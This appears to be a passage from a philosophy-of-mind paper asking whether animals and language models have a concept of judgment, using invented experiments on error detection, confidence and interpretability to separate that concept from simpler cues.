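A language model could count the lines in several files, get 40 for one of them, and later see a program report 42 for that file. In half of the conversations, a log would show that someone had added two lines after the model counted. In the other half, the log would show no change, which means the model miscounted. Whether the model recounts the other files only when it miscounted is more informative than whether it writes "I was wrong" at the right times. Liu and colleagues note that researchers often use "metacognition" for a model's reflecting on and revising its output. But changing 40 to 42 is the right revision in both cases, so it doesn't show that the model distinguishes a miscount from a change in the file.

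#### Comparing two judgments

Suppose an animal judges the same pair of pictures twice, and answers "same" in dim light and "different" in good light. If nobody has changed the pictures, one of the answers must be wrong. The experimenter could then remove the pictures and let the animal withdraw one answer. An animal that thinks about how it reached each answer should withdraw the one from the dim light. But an animal might also do this because it remembers the other answer better, so the experimenter should sometimes show the pictures in dim light last, when that answer would be fresher in memory.

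A model could answer a question once from a complete table and once from a table with missing rows. Researchers would then remove both tables, leave a note of which table each answer came from, and ask the model to withdraw one answer. An outside reader could also choose correctly from the note, but that doesn't matter here because the test is for a concept of judgment, not privileged access.

### An invented experiment

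One experiment could combine several of these tests. Suppose an animal judges 100 hard and 100 easy pairs of pictures as same or different, and gets 30 of the hard pairs and 10 of the easy pairs wrong. Later, with the pictures gone, the experimenter shows it each of its answers again, next to a symbol that had appeared with the pair. The animal can mark the answer or leave it alone. It earns food for marking a wrong answer and loses food for marking a right one, but it finds out its total only at the end.

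An animal that uses only difficulty as a cue will mark hard pairs. If it marks 26 of them without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones, it will catch about 8 errors and mark 18 right answers by mistake.

An animal might instead remember the pictures well enough to take a second reading, as noisy as the first. To get 70% of the hard pairs and 90% of the easy pairs right, it needs mean evidence of 0.52 on the hard pairs and 1.28 on the easy ones, rather than the 1 used for the dots. If it marks every answer in which its confidence falls below 50%, it will also mark about 26 answers, but most of them will be wrong.

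The experimenter could then add three tests. In the first, the animal judges a pair correctly and then sees someone swap one of the pictures, so that its old answer no longer fits. In the second, it reviews another animal's answers about pictures it can't see, including some answers that the other animal gave from behind a blurring screen. In the third, it reviews pairs that it judged once in dim light and once in good light.

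| What the animal reviews | Difficulty cue | Second reading | Concept of judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 wrong answers on hard pairs | Marks 8 | Marks 12 | Marks 12 |
| 70 right answers on hard pairs | Marks 18 | Marks 6 | Marks 6 |
| 10 wrong answers on easy pairs | Marks 0 | Marks 7 | Marks 7 |
| 90 right answers on easy pairs | Marks 0 | Marks 1 | Marks 1 |
| Right answers whose pictures someone then swapped | Marks only hard pairs | Marks most of them | Marks few of them |
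| Another animal's answers | Ignores the screen | Ignores the screen | Marks more answers from behind the blurring screen |
| Answers in dim and in good light | Marks the dim-light answer even if the two agree | Marks whichever answer conflicts with its memory of the pictures | Marks the dim-light answer, mainly when the two conflict |

Easy pairs show most clearly whether an animal relies on a difficulty cue or on a second reading of the evidence. An animal that relies on difficulty detects none of its errors on easy pairs, while one with a second reading detects a larger share of its errors on easy pairs than on hard ones, because it seldom misreads clear evidence twice.

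The numbers are the same whether the animal is using a second reading or a concept of judgment, because an animal with the concept would still need evidence about the pictures and may have nothing better than its memory. So even very accurate marking of the original 200 answers wouldn't show that the animal has the concept. Passing the additional tests could show this, but failing them would be weaker evidence that it lacks the concept, since the animal might not care about another animal's answers or might have forgotten the lighting.

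### Could a subtler rule explain the results?

A skeptic can always propose another rule to explain the result. An animal that leaves its answers alone after a swap may have learned to ignore differences that appear after a person touches the pictures. One that distrusts answers from behind the blurring screen may avoid anything connected with that screen. Povinelli and Vonk argue similarly that chimpanzees' ability to read behavior is enough to explain their results.

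No single result can rule out every such explanation, but the rules differ from test to test, and skeptics often propose them only after seeing the result. The hypothesis that an animal has a concept of judgment predicts in advance that it will pass all the tests. Suppose an animal without the concept has a 30% chance of having a suitable rule for any one test. If these chances are independent, its chance of passing four different tests is less than 1%.

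A state is very close to what "concept of judgment" means here if it covers both an animal's own judgments and others', works for new subjects, and distinguishes mistakes from changes in the world. If the skeptic instead proposes a single rule that does all this, they would be describing how the animal has the concept rather than explaining its behavior without one.

This reply is less convincing for language models. A model can learn a huge number of separate patterns, and the same training text could supply a suitable pattern for every test. Its successes may therefore not be independent, and passing four tests could be only slightly better evidence than passing one.

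### Models have learned how people talk about judging

A model that has learned from human writing about mistakes and doubts could imitate someone with a concept of judgment without having the concept itself. But children also learn to talk about beliefs from other people, and Davidson thought that a thinker could get the concept only through language. So learning from human writing makes a model's words weaker evidence that it has the concept, but doesn't show that it lacks it.

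A model may judge whether it can answer a question using only a general idea of what is hard. Researchers can partly rule this out with questions on which the model's errors differ from those people would expect, because the model couldn't recognize its unusual strengths and weaknesses from that general idea alone. Numerical questions are one example, since some of the models Ackerman tested delegated them despite being good at them.

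More thoroughly, researchers could train a model on text without any talk of judging. Deleting words such as "believe" and "mistake" wouldn't be enough, because a sentence like "Ana opened the fridge to get the milk, but Ben had drunk it" conveys a false belief without either word. Researchers would also have to remove corrections, disagreements, many jokes and most detective stories. To find out whether this had damaged the model in other ways, they could train another model with the same amount of unrelated text removed.

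They could then teach the model the word "blick" using only its own errors in arithmetic, and test whether it applies the word to people's errors and to errors in other subjects. Success would be strong evidence that the model was not just repeating human talk about mistakes, provided the deletions were thorough. Failure would be hard to interpret, because the model might have learned the concept if the text had not been deleted, as children may learn it from conversation.

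### Evidence from inside the system

Behavior alone may not distinguish a concept from a large collection of rules, so researchers also need to know how a system produces its behavior. Singh and colleagues compare what they are looking for to *reflection* in programming. An ordinary program might use a stored price to calculate a bill. A reflective program can also look up a description of that stored value, for example that it is a whole number called "price", and act on the description. A language model may use its activations without representing them in this way.

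Singh and colleagues propose looking for a second-order process that researchers can separate from the process that produces the answer. They treat such a process as a sign of metarepresentation, not as part of its definition. They criticize only the claim that models inspect their own internal states, so their criticism doesn't apply to a model that works out its own judgments by interpreting itself, as Carruthers thinks people do.

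Having a process for confidence that is separate from the choice isn't enough to show a concept of judgment either, since an alarm can be separate from the machine it monitors and still have no such concept. Fleming and Daw describe an experiment by Komura and colleagues in which monkeys judged the direction of motion and could opt out. When the researchers switched off neurons in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain, the monkeys opted out more often but were just as accurate when they answered. These neurons seem to affect confidence separately from the choice.

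A more informative test would check whether the system uses the same process for different judgments. Researchers could switch off the pulvinar neurons while a monkey bets on another monkey's answers. If its bets didn't change, the neurons would probably be part of a signal for the monkey's own choices. If its bets on the other monkey also fell, the neurons might contribute to something more general, though the monkey might have become more cautious about everything. Bets on something that isn't a judgment, such as which of two cups a ball will roll into, would help test for that general caution.

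Researchers could alter the state in a language model that goes with recognizing a judgment as false, so that the model treats "the bread is fresh" as a false judgment. If the state is part of a concept of judgment, the model should then also conclude that the bread isn't fresh, distrust other judgments based on the same evidence, and criticize anyone else who made the same judgment. Since a bridge can be unsafe but not false, the change should not make the model doubt that a rusty bridge will hold.
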